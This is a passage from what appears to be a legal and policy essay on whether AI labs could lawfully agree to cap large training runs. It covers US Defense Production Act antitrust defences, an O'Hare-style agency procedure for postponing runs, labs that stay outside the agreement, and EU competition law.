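Anthropic's delay could make it harder for the Attorney General to find that nothing less restrictive would work, because it shows that a company can slow down by itself. Federal restrictions also delayed several models in 2026 without any agreement between competitors. An official could reasonably ask why labs need an agreement if the government can restrict a dangerous model directly.

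The labs would reply that six weeks at one company is no substitute for six months across the industry. A lab that stops alone may only hand the lead to a less careful competitor, so each has a reason to continue even if all would prefer to stop. This is a strong argument for some collective limit, but a weaker one for this cap. The Attorney General might insist on a cap that applies only after a model fails a test.

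Approval would probably take longer than the six-month cap itself, so the labs would need an agreement and a plan of action in place beforehand, with a clear description of the event that would start the cap. Subscribers whose antitrust suit failed might still try to sue the labs under consumer protection law.

Section 708 could lawfully support a cap if the president and the Attorney General both believed that larger training runs were an immediate danger. As of December 2026, the administration's public position makes that unlikely.

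### Each lab makes its offer to an official

Congress could avoid many of these problems by adapting the procedure the FAA used for flights at O'Hare in 2004. Suppose the five labs together plan eight training runs larger than the cap, and an agency thinks it can safely supervise three of them over the next six months.

1. The agency publishes the size of run that concerns it, the reason for its concern, and its target of five postponements. It does not set a target for any particular lab.
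2. Each lab meets officials alone, with a transcriber present, and offers to postpone or shrink specific runs. It can make its offer depend on the agency reaching the overall target, but not on what a named competitor does.
3. The agency adds up the offers and tells the labs the total without saying who offered what. If the total falls short, it holds another round of private meetings.
4. The agency issues a binding order that covers every lab training above that size, including any that refused to take part. The order ends after six months unless the agency publishes new evidence for extending it.
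5. Evaluators inside each lab check compliance and report only to the agency.

As at O'Hare, no lab would need a rival's promise before making an offer. If the agency wanted to stop all eight runs, it could order the same limit for every lab without collecting offers. That would be simpler and give labs no reason to exaggerate their plans, but it would be unequal in another way, because a lab that had just finished a large run would lose less than one about to start.

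Allowing three runs creates a harder problem, because the labs that keep them could gain a long lead. The agency might reserve the runs for labs that passed the strictest security and safety checks. Labs would have more reason than airlines to hold back their offers, because a large training run can help a lab build its next model. Airlines competed for valuable landing slots, but the slots did not help them design their next generation of aircraft.

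The O'Hare law covers only airports, and the FAA already had the power to impose cuts. An equivalent law for AI would need to do the following:

- give an agency power to limit training runs, with a clear standard for when it may do so
- require labs to disclose planned runs confidentially and admit inspectors
- fix how long an order can last and let labs challenge it in court
- protect labs that follow the procedure from federal and state antitrust suits

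The first requirement matters most, because an agency without the power to issue an order could only collect voluntary promises. A clear standard would help answer the objection about delegated power that defeated the New Deal codes. The antitrust protection would matter less than it does for a private pause, because the labs would have made no promises to one another. It would mainly discourage lawsuits claiming that the labs had secretly coordinated their offers.

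A president might try to issue such an order under Title I of the DPA, though this would stretch a power meant for allocating scarce goods. Section 707 protects companies from damages for obeying a DPA order, even if a court later finds it invalid. But section 708 provides that no other part of the act creates an antitrust defence, so the labs' defence would have to be that each was following an order. Title I, unlike section 708, could also lapse on December 11.

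### Companies that do not sign, and authorities abroad

A voluntary agreement binds only the companies that join it. If only four of the five labs accepted the cap, the fifth could keep training larger models and win the others' customers. Anthropic has warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up.

The four labs might pressure the fifth, for example by asking chip makers and cloud companies not to supply it. That could turn an already doubtful agreement into a boycott. The section 708 defence would cover such pressure only if it fell within the approved agreement or plan, and an Attorney General required to choose the least anticompetitive option would have good reason to exclude it. Congress could bind the fifth lab by statute if it operated in the United States, but could not stop a Chinese lab from training in China. Amodei's plan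 therefore includes talks with China, and he also wants the United States to keep its export controls.

Section 708 cannot protect the labs from foreign competition authorities either. European Union law prohibits agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment", which describes a training cap more directly than anything in the Sherman Act. The law applies to foreign companies whose agreements affect competition in Europe, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide annual sales. Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, has its own law against such agreements.

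The European Commission has already punished rivals for holding back a technology. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler over systems that clean diesel exhaust. The companies could have cleaned the exhaust better than the law required, but they avoided competing on this. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. AI labs that slowed development for the sake of safety would have a more sympathetic motive than the car makers, who held back a cleaner technology.

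European law allows some restrictive agreements if they bring benefits that consumers share and that could not be achieved otherwise. But an EU regulation on joint research, which Felstead quotes, gives "a quicker launch" of new products as an example of those benefits, and a cap on training would delay launches. The labs could ask the Commission for informal guidance before signing, but it might be unreceptive, since Law360 reported in September 2026 that the EU's antitrust chief saw competition in AI as a way to reduce AI's risks.

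A binding US order would probably protect the labs better in Europe than US permission to make an agreement. European courts do not hold companies responsible for conduct that national law required, but it is unclear whether they would treat an American order the same way.
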